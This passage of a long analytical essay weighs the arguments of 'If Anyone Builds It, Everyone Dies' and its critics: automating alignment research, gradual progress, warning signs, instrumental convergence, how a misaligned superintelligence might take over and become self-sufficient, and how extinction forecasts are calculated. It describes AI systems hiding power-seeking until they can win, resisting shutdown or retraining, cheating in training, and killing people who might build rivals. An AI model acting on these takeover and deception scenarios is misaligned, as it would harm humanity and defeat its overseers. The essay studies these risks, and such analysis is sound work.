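The first agents in the chain would only have to follow instructions on tasks much like those in their training. They wouldn't need to be safe with unlimited power, a standard joshc calls the "god emperor test" and thinks most people would fail. He mentions a seemingly kind college friend who said that, given the option, he would kill everyone and replace them with a material optimized to feel pleasure.

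Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan to have AIs find the solution is circular. As Kraus quotes them, an AI able to find it "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy." They also say people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they call "we'll just have the AIs do the hard parts" a sign of an immature field. They compare the field to half a dozen alchemists in the year 1100 who each have a plan for turning lead into gold, none of which would work.

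Much depends on whether an AI can be capable enough to help with alignment before it is dangerous. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future AIs will have useful ideas about alignment while being safe enough not to murder people. joshc thinks the work needs only large numbers of competent AIs, not one that exceeds human geniuses. Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that there will be no period when AIs are both useful for this work and safe enough to use. But an AI that is safe enough to use can still give bad advice, and somebody has to recognize when it does.

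Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people can judge some kinds of alignment research better than others. Some of it is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. The work of the agents that trained ten known faults out of other models was even easier to judge, because benchmarks scored the results. Other questions are more conceptual, and people check the answers mainly by thinking about them. Carlsmith expects more trouble there, though he hopes that automated experimenters could test and improve the AIs that do the conceptual work. Hubinger says the misbehaving characters researchers have found so far are an easy version of the problem, because anyone can confirm that they are misaligned.

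Small errors could also accumulate along the chain. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 49% chance of surviving 35. joshc expects errors to shrink instead, because an AI that follows instructions fairly well should build a successor that follows them better. If the risk of failure started at 2% and halved with each step, the total risk would stay below 4% however long the chain became. Nobody has run such a chain far enough to find out which pattern is right.

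Meanwhile the same AIs would be making AI more capable. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the growth of its own abilities, and in the other it speeds up safety research and other protections. The first could easily be faster. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicted that a science of AI would probably increase AI's power far sooner than it solved alignment. Carlsmith agreed, in a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. He thinks restraint in making AI more capable is extremely important even if the plan works. joshc would also like the option to pause, and suggests that automated researchers could do more than a decade's worth of human work in a single year.

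*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes a simpler objection. The companies don't think they can solve the problem themselves, so they intend to hand it to slightly superhuman AIs, which nobody has done before. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but a weaker reason to predict that it will fail, since a new method can work.

### Would gradual progress allow more attempts?

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, made the step-by-step approach central to his *Mini-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans would align or control an AI slightly weaker than themselves, then use its help to do the same with one at their own level, and then use the help of both with a stronger one. He complains that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, which he considers crucial. He argues that in that period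 people could use vast amounts of AI labor to align the next generation, and would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

Collier thinks the authors depend on the premise of a "fast takeoff", in which AI leaps from below human ability to far above it, but she found only two sentences about it in the introduction and no defense of it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one attempt. She also recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but they have spent years there. She explained in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she doesn't claim gradual progress would guarantee safety.

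Scott Alexander found the same assumption in the book's story about Sable, an AI that escapes from its laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* objects that Sable becomes dangerous through an invented technique that makes it much more capable when it runs on many chips at once. Alexander thinks this lets the authors replace a world of competing AIs that improve over years with one AI that suddenly turns dangerous. But Sable escapes and gains its hold over people without a rapid intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. It puts off becoming a full superintelligence until late in the story, when it has worked out how to align its successor.

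Kraus thinks the people in the story are implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. In 2026 real companies tested their models extensively and published accounts of their break-ins, so Kraus was right that people would notice more than they do in the story.

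Yudkowsky has replied to Collier that his argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. His colleagues at MIRI explain why with the example of a ruler who tries to prevent a coup by giving his general only one new soldier a day. The army eventually grows large enough for a coup, but everything the ruler knows about the general comes from when it was too small. Someone in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* made the same point, writing that continuous motion from Before to After "does not change the need to generalize" from one to the other.

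This reply answers the strongest form of Collier's claim. However many attempts developers get at aligning weaker AIs, there will be a first AI that could take over. Kraus asks why the authors expect such a sharp divide between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that aren't. The example of the general shows that the divide can be in what an AI is able to do, without a sudden jump in its intelligence.

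But gradual progress reduces the other differences. If the last AI that couldn't take over is almost as capable as the first that could, their minds are probably similar, so developers can expect much of what they know about the earlier one to apply to the later one. Good behavior that depended on fear of failure would disappear once an AI could succeed, but a real aversion to seizing power might remain. The ruler can't easily tell which of these has kept his general loyal.

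The break may also be less clean than the example suggests. A general's chance of success rises gradually, and an impatient one might try when his chance was only 10%. An AI that expected its makers to replace it with one with different goals would have a reason to hurry. Some alignment researchers add that there would be many Bobs, working first as interns, then as managers and mayors. If they all wanted power, every one of them would have to hide it perfectly while making mistakes at other work. These researchers expect a series of growing failures long before any AI could take over.

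In an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill also argued for training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. An AI with the wrong goals might then prefer a safe wage to a dangerous rebellion. MIRI replies that seizing control is sometimes the safer choice, for example when people might otherwise build a rival AI, and that an AI would have no reason to keep a bargain once it could take what it wanted. Such contracts look most useful in the Before period, when they could also secure honest help with research.

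### Warnings that nobody can read

Earlier failures would help only if people knew what to do about them. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the *Titan*, a submersible that OceanGate used to take tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. When critics warned that its carbon-fiber hull would fail, the company pointed to the sensors that monitored it. On July 15, 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency. The *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded on June 18, 2023, killing everyone aboard.

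Outside experts had correctly predicted the danger, because engineers understand how hulls fail. The authors argue that even a careful AI company might not know which measurements matter. They write in *Will there be warning shots?* that there may be no clear warning while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous, and that people will get used to escape attempts that become slightly more competent each time.

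The events of 2026 support only part of this. The authors' charge that companies have not reacted meaningfully to warnings is now too strong, since Anthropic threw away days of training and repaired its training tasks after finding faults. But a company can train away the visible sign of a problem without fixing the problem, as OpenAI's experiment with a cheating model showed. A series of such repairs would keep improving results while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous, without making the first dangerous AI any safer.

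### What depends on speed

The claim that developers will face a first critical test holds however fast AI improves. It shows that there is a serious risk but not how large the risk is, and MacAskill can accept it while putting the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%. The claim that developers will fail the test is much easier to defend if there is an intelligence explosion, because the AI they faced in that test would be very unlike any that people had studied, and they would have little time to learn from the ones in between.

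MacAskill does expect AI progress to accelerate. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year would bring three to five years' worth of progress at recent rates, and he puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20%. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he cites as a statement of his views, warns that the world won't have time for "slow trial and error". Faster progress would make his step-by-step plan harder to carry out, though AI would also speed up safety research.

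If progress is slower, the authors' argument depends on their low opinion of the field. Their colleagues at MIRI say that extra time would help about as much as giving an alchemist ten years instead of one. They consider present research insufficient but not irrelevant, and object when critics say otherwise. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, when the research could include years of work by AIs. Nobody has a way to measure how much would be enough, and joshc thinks the book's arguments are compatible with any probability of takeover from 10% to 90%.

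## How alien goals would lead to human extinction

Suppose developers fail that first critical test, and a superintelligence with goals nobody intended is free to act. Its goals might have nothing to do with people, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why it would kill anyone. They also have to explain how it would keep itself running afterwards.

In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares said of the AI's motive that "the problem is utter indifference." An AI can do almost anything better with more resources, and people are using some of the resources it could take.

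### Different goals, similar means

This argument is older than the book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such aims, which are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such aims "basic drives", but Bostrom thought the word wrongly suggested an inner urge. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, for example, but people do it because the alternative would interfere with everything else they want.

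One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more decimals. It would stop calculating them if people switched it off or retrained it to prefer poetry, so it has a reason to resist both. While people are stronger, its best plan may be to make itself useful in return for computer time. Bostrom warns that the AI would stop behaving well as soon as it expected to get more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

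An AI might attempt a takeover even if its chance of success were small. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that cooperating would bring the AI 10¹⁵ more decimals, a successful takeover 10¹⁸, and a failed attempt none. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt would bring *p* × 10¹⁸ decimals on average, which is better than cooperating whenever *p* is above one in a thousand. The AI would still do better to wait if it expected its chances to improve. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that an AI would rebel at worse odds as it became more efficient, because it could do more with whatever it seized.

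The pi calculator is dangerous partly because it can never finish, but a goal that seems easy to finish may also be unsafe. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, but it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking. If the chance of a mistake starts at 1% and each check halves it, the tenth check still lowers it slightly. An AI with no other goal would keep acquiring resources for more checks.

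Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his condition that using the extra resources has no relevant downside for the AI. Suppose the AI minds taking the resources for another check as much as it would mind a 0.01% chance of having miscounted. It would then stop after the sixth check, because the seventh would reduce the risk of a miscount by less than that. Instrumental convergence gives an AI reasons to seize resources, but other motives can outweigh those reasons, and Carlsmith's proposal for AIs that refuse certain actions relies on this.

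Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore keep a goal like calculating pi, though some people hope it would recognize the goal as pointless and choose a better one. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. This argument shows only that a brilliant AI with a pointless goal is possible. Judging whether training is likely to produce one requires evidence about the goals AIs learn.

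### Two ways to die

According to TechSpot, Soares described two ways people might die once an AI no longer needed them in the October 2026 interview. One was that the AI might kill them deliberately, because they could try to shut it down or build a competing system. Ordinary people might pose little threat to a superintelligence, but people who had built one could build another with different goals, which would be a serious rival.

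People might also die as a side effect of machines reshaping the planet to suit themselves. Soares compared this to people building a skyscraper on top of an ants' nest without any ill will toward the ants. Bateman added that people harm wildlife mostly by taking over habitat, not by hunting. Bateman also mentioned the book's examples of an AI that uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere or builds so many factories that the world overheats.

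The overheating would occur because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts. After ten doublings, it would use about 20,000 terawatts, or a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and that much extra heat would warm the surface by something like 10°C. A few more doublings would make the planet unlivable. This would happen even if the AI had no plan concerning people, as long as it had a use for the energy and no reason to stop. Soares told Bateman that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors but that a superintelligence transforming the planet would not.

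### Becoming self-sufficient

Soares told Thompson that the real question was "how does it become self-sufficient?", though interviewers usually ask him how an AI would kill everyone. Today's AIs depend on people to operate power plants and make chips. A post on the AI Impacts blog concludes that an AI that killed all humans under present conditions would destroy itself, because the grid would fail and nobody would replace broken parts.

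A reply on the AI Impacts blog objects that the post overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce the problem. It suggests imagining what a human with an AI's likely influence, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, could do to help machines keep running without people. The AI would have time to prepare while people were still alive and working for it.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate that Clara Collier moderated for *Asterisk*, is about when AI systems might control enough factories, mines and robots to keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

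Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Their hands lack the fine touch of human hands, and a robot that needed factory repairs every week could not replace a human body, which lasts for decades and heals itself. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots.

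Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their brains, which AI is improving quickly. She understands that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, after ten doublings it would reach about 10 million a year, for a total of about 20 million robots. That is the same order of magnitude as the number of people she guesses it takes to sustain today's AIs, which is tens of millions. But the calculation assumes that the doubling never slows and that the robots can do the work, and Lee doubts both assumptions.

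They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every worker in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have good commercial reasons to train AIs on this kind of work, and that more intelligent AIs could relearn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines modeled on living cells. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

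An AI could become largely independent of people before it could do without them completely. Lee and Cotra both think that an AI could eventually run a society in which people wearing cameras and earpieces did the remaining physical jobs on its instructions. Lee expects this to be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, spread across the world's mines, forests and cable networks. Cotra thinks the number matters a great deal, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people could get by with volunteers and people it had coerced.

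The slowness of industry is therefore a good objection to quick extinction but a weaker one to eventual extinction. Companies want to automate mines and factories anyway, so an AI with alien goals could help them and wait. It also wouldn't need a complete economy when it acted, as long as the existing machines lasted until it could build new ones. Waiting would be risky, since people might notice something wrong or train a rival. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict, and an AI that feared discovery or a rival could act too early, kill everyone, and then break down for lack of spare parts.

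### How much the Carlsen comparison proves

Soares can't say how a superintelligence would win, just as someone about to play Magnus Carlsen can't say which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict all of Carlsen's moves would be as good at chess as he is. Bostrom similarly thinks people can predict that a superintelligence will seek resources but not how, because it may find methods that would never occur to them.

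We can be confident that Carlsen would beat a club player because he has a long record of results, and chess ratings turn past results into predictions. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Carlsen's rating is around 2,840, which is 1,200 points above a club player rated 1,640, so his expected score against that player is about 0.999. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity, because there are no past results to base it on.

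Chess also gives both players the same pieces, whereas in a real conflict humanity would start with nearly all the resources, including the power plants, the armies and the computers the AI runs on. Even Carlsen would lose to a club player if he began with only a king and pawns. Bateman raised a similar objection when he said that early humans rose to power with nobody smarter watching them, ready to switch them off. Soares agreed that this gives people "more of a chance", and that they might recover from some early losses of control. But he doubts that they would use their advantages well. He recalled people assuring him ten years ago that nobody would ever connect an AI to the internet and that only trained gatekeepers would talk to it.

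The lack of fixed rules could help the AI more than it helps people. A chess player knows every legal move, but Soares prefers to compare humanity to people in 1800 trying to work out how to fight a modern army. They wouldn't recognize many of the weapons. He also mentioned minds that think 10,000 times as fast as a human, which would get through 27 years of thought in a day. Faster thinking wouldn't speed up physical processes, though, such as concrete setting or an experiment that takes a week.

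*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, challenges the idea that intelligence brings control. It argues that some complex systems can't be predicted by any shortcut, so an AI trying to steer civilization would face many of the same uncertainties as human planners, including markets and societies that react to what it does. This is a good reason to doubt any elaborate plan that depends on every step working. It is less reassuring in a contest, because an AI would only have to cope with uncertainty better than its opponents, and wrecking a complex system takes much less foresight than running one. The review also claims that language models predict without steering and can't act in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the break-ins of 2026.

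The comparison with Carlsen therefore explains why people can expect the AI to win without knowing its method, but it doesn't show how much smarter the AI would have to be to make up for starting with so few pieces.

In the second part of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe one possible scenario. Their fictional AI, Sable, starts with a set of hard math problems. Its training has left it with tendencies to pursue knowledge and never waste a scarce resource. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, on the book's website, calls these tendencies the seeds of preferences that nobody intended. Those preferences lead to its escape and, eventually, the virus. Gioino reports that Soares expects a real escape to go faster because of what he called "an intelligence explosion". The story illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it, and an implausible move by Sable wouldn't show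 that every other route would fail.

### Trading with people

A well-known principle in economics, *comparative advantage*, gives a reason to think that even a far more capable AI would gain from trading with people. Suppose that in a day an AI can make 1,000 chips or 1,000 tools, and a person can make only one chip or five tools. For each tool it makes, the AI gives up one chip it could have made instead, while the person gives up only a fifth of a chip. If the person makes five tools and sells them to the AI for two and a half chips, both come out ahead. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this principle to AI, arguing that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can therefore specialize and trade with them.

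In this example the AI gains two and a half chips a day by trading instead of making its own tools. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could run a machine that makes 20 chips a day, the AI would gain more by taking them. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem compares trading with being left alone, and has no bearing on whether one side could do better by killing the other and taking its property. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* adds that human nations seldom gain from conquest because most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which take time to rebuild. An AI that could replace both using few resources would have less reason to avoid conquest.

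Trade might not keep people alive even if the AI respected their property. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not whether the pay will be enough to live on. Horses, for example, can still pull carts, but there are fewer of them than there used to be.

This objection is strongest in the years before an AI has its own robots, when it still needs people and could gain from trading with them. After that, trade protects people only if something else, such as law or force, already prevents the AI from taking what they have.

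### An AI that cares a little

Many horses are still alive because some people like them. *But why would the AI kill us?* accepts that an AI that liked humans in this way wouldn't kill them, and considers the common hope that an AI would care about them at least a little.

A tiny bit of concern for humans might be enough, because sparing humanity could require only a tiny share of an AI's resources. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI able to build in space could leave people their sunlight and still have nearly all of the Sun's energy, along with the other planets. If it cared about human survival even a billionth as much as about everything else, the sacrifice might be worthwhile. The AI would have to give up a larger share in the early years, when it could build only on Earth.

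Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that niceness isn't a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and many preferences slightly like human ones would do people no good. For example, an AI trained to please its users might come to care about something like satisfied customers. It could then build artificial customers that are easier to satisfy, and *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that it might make them out of the material in human bodies. People would be safe only if the AI preferred actual humans to anything else it could make from the same resources.

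This reply shows that a trace of concern might not save anyone, but not that the right kind of concern is improbable. Training doesn't produce random goals, and companies train their models on a huge number of examples in which the welfare of real people matters. Experts are still arguing about this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well AIs are likely to treat people once they greatly outnumber and outthink them, and about how much it matters that present AIs mostly seem nice.

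### Several AIs

Several companies are building models of similar ability, but the argument so far considers only one AI facing humanity. An AI with rivals would risk retaliation, and some of the rivals might side with people. Bostrom concedes that other powerful agents complicate his argument in ways nobody fully understands. For instance, a latecomer may gain nothing by trying to expand if others have already claimed the available resources.

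A balance among AIs would not necessarily protect people. If none of them cared about humans, they could divide Earth's resources among themselves, as European powers divided Africa without consulting the people who lived there. Bostrom also suggests that AIs could make deals that people can't. An AI able to change its own goals could give itself a final goal of keeping its promises, then let other AIs inspect its goals to confirm this. Nobody has yet built an AI that can prove its intentions this way, and developers can't currently read a model's goals.

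Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent if there were enough of them. AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. It is harder to say whether they would coordinate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, but they were doing similar tasks for the same company. AIs from rival companies with different strange goals would have less in common. Having several AIs would offer people real protection if at least one powerful AI wanted humans to survive, but developers would still have to solve the problem of giving an AI the right goals.

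### Takeover with survivors

An AI could take control of the world and leave people alive. If it disarmed them and took away their computers, they could no longer shut it down or build a rival, and it would lose its main reason to kill them deliberately. The main danger to them would then come from the AI reshaping the planet. That danger is greatest with an AI like the pi calculator, which always has a use for more material. An AI that wanted only a secure power supply and a modest amount of land might never use up the oxygen.

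Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that humans would have to stay safe for as long as the AI existed. People left alive because the AI did not yet need their land would have no way to resist once it did. They would be safe only if the AI's ambitions had a limit, or if it cared about them in the right way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many strange preferences to have at least one that could never be fully satisfied. This is plausible, but much less certain than the claim that a superintelligence would find resources useful.

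Distinguishing takeover from extinction can change a forecast considerably. Someone who gave a 70% chance of an AI takeover, and a 70% chance that a takeover would lead to extinction, would put the chance of extinction at 49%. That forecast is extremely pessimistic but still below Soares's "more than 50%", even without a deadline.

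## From "if built" to "more than 50% within ten years"

Adding a deadline can only lower such a figure, and the book's thesis has none. Soares's ten-year probability also depends on how soon companies could build a superintelligence and on whether anybody stops them:

P(extinction within ten years) = P(feasible in time) × P(not halted) × P(extinction if built)

P(feasible in time) is the chance that companies, if left alone, could build a superintelligence early enough for everyone to be dead by October 2036. P(not halted) is the chance that they then build it, without governments stopping them or the companies stopping themselves. P(extinction if built) is the chance that everyone dies if they do. The book is almost entirely about P(extinction if built).

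In the interview Soares gave only a total. The numbers below are illustrations of how the multiplication works, not his estimates.

| P(feasible in time) | P(not halted) | P(extinction if built) | P(extinction within ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The top row shows one way to get just over 50%. In the middle row, a critic accepts the timing but thinks developers will probably get alignment right, or that people would survive a takeover. In the bottom row, someone agrees with almost all of the book but thinks companies have only a 50% chance of building a superintelligence within ten years.

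A product of probabilities is never larger than the smallest of them, so Soares's forecast of more than 50% requires all three to be above one half. If the other two are 0.8 and 0.75, for example, P(extinction if built) has to exceed 0.83. At 0.6, extinction would still be "the most likely outcome" if superintelligence were built, but the product would be only 0.36.

For the forecast to come true, a superintelligence must be built and must kill everyone within ten years. Suppose one appears in 2034 but needs another five years to build the robots and factories that would let it do without people. If it waits until then to kill everyone, the deaths will fit the book's claim but come after the forecast's deadline. Timothy B. Lee, who gives machines less than a 10% chance of becoming self-sufficient within 20 years, could accept that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and still expect people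 to be alive in 2036.

The formula also leaves out some ways the forecast could come true, such as many AIs defeating humanity without being superintelligent. Including them would raise the total somewhat.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls, about where things will end up, from hard calls, about when and how they will get there. They think it is an easy call that Magnus Carlsen would beat a club player at chess, and that humanity would go extinct if anyone built a superintelligence by present methods. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they put the date of its development among the hard calls, which they "do not pretend to be able to make".

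Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. When he wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons, he couldn't have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

They stress that not knowing the date doesn't mean it is far away. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. Their forecast moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 the year after that. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. In 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* suggested that flying machines might take a million years or more.

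In all these examples, progress came sooner than expected, but in others it came later. Lee, for instance, expected delivery robots to be everywhere by now. Surprises are a reason to consider a wide range of dates, but they make an early date more likely only if progress usually comes sooner than expected. In AI it mostly has, at least since 2021.

Giving a probability for a ten-year period is less demanding than predicting a date. Soares can consistently say that he doesn't know the year and that extinction is more likely than not to come before 2036. But that is still a hard call, and he and Yudkowsky say they have no special knowledge about timing, so a reader who trusts him about alignment has no particular reason to trust this forecast.

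### What Soares estimated before

Soares has put numbers on the separate steps at least once. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 was about 5%, a figure he called "highly-unstable, subjective". An existential catastrophe here includes a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumed that the earlier steps had happened.

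Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* calls the 5% much too low and gives his own off-the-cuff estimates for the same six steps, rounded to the nearest 5%. Carlsmith's numbers below come from the summary in *AI probability trees Joe Carlsmith 2022*, which notes that he no longer fully endorses them.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes plans and understands the world | 65% | 85% |
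| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than ones that only seem aligned | 40% | 90% |
| Some misaligned systems do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, mainly because the two men disagreed about what would happen after somebody built the AI. If Carlsmith had adopted only Soares's 85% for when such AI would be possible, his total would have risen from about 5% to about 7%. If he had adopted only Soares's numbers for the difficulty of alignment and for disempowerment, it would have risen to 27%.

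For a shorter version with three steps, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He thought both totals were probably too low. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a condensed version of Carlsmith's report, says that he raised his own estimate to above 10% a year later.

The 77% covers almost half a century, from 2021 to 2070. A constant annual risk over that period would give about 26% in any ten years. Soares wouldn't have spread the risk evenly, but the comparison shows roughly how much more pessimistic "more than 50%" within a decade is.

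Timing probably explains most of that change, because his estimates for the later steps were already close to certainty. In the three-step version, he put the chance that things would go catastrophically wrong once such AI was possible at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If he still thinks so, and expects the catastrophe to be extinction, a ten-year total above 50% requires P(feasible in time) to be above about 0.55. He wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from "we have more time than I expect". When Carlsmith asked about AI that arrived after 2070, Soares said the odds would be much better.

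In the comments, he also described what would change his mind about dates. He called his state of knowledge "penultimate", since he knew of no project on the brink of success but wouldn't have been shocked to hear of one. He thought success might take two years, ten or twenty. He also thought that once AI could contribute significantly to AI research, the world would be in the endgame, which might last three months or three years. By that standard, evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is a reason to expect superintelligence soon.

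### Can multiplying make a risk look too small?

Soares objected to Carlsmith's method as well as his numbers. He argued that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each step something like 50%. Multiplying three such steps gives 12.5%, and multiplying six gives about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Soares calls this the "multi-stage fallacy". His example is Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who split Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and put his chances at about 2%.

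The steps may share a cause, in which case multiplying their average probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI research is easy to automate, superintelligence arrives within ten years with a probability of 0.9, and it kills everyone with a probability of 0.9 because nobody has time to learn from earlier models. In the other, progress is slow and both probabilities are 0.3. Each probability averages 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 0.36, but the correct answer is the average of 0.81 and 0.09, which is 0.45. To get 0.45 from the formula, P(extinction if built) has to be raised from 0.6 to 0.75, because an early superintelligence is more likely to be in the dangerous kind of world.

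Soares also points out that the result depends on which outcome a forecaster splits into steps. In his example, to survive until 2070 humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are good at it. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. He says these aren't his numbers either.

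Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require several things to happen, and that multiplying probabilities is the right method for those, such as a prediction that you'll win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might survive with less than 20 years or with mediocre researchers. He thought the difficulty of alignment had little to do with how soon AI arrives, which would make the shared causes less important.

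The ten-year forecast is the kind of prediction Carlsmith had in mind. Soares can argue that the three probabilities are higher than a cautious person would guess, and that they rise together. But his forecast still requires somebody to build the AI soon.

### How soon companies could build it

The most direct evidence about the pace of progress appeared shortly after the interview. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week METR study, conducted from August to October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The METR team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively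 attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

The estimate is highly uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies reduced it to 1.4. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, where a company could improve quickly without improving as much at things like strategy or persuasion. Outsiders can't check the central estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

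The range matters for a ten-year forecast. Ten years would bring 20 years' worth of progress at twice the old pace, 14 at 1.4 times, and only 11 at 1.1 times. If superintelligence needs another 15 years of progress at the old pace, it would arrive in 2034 at twice that pace, but in 2037, too late for Soares's forecast, at 1.4 times. But AI might speed up the research more and more, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

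Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, drew much stronger conclusions from the same assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability very close to what Soares means by superintelligence.

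They tried several ways of extending current trends. Extrapolating AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research is worth doing, gave the summer of 2027. Extending Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI already does gave late 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's own larger model gave February 2027 after they discarded every run that didn't match METR's findings.

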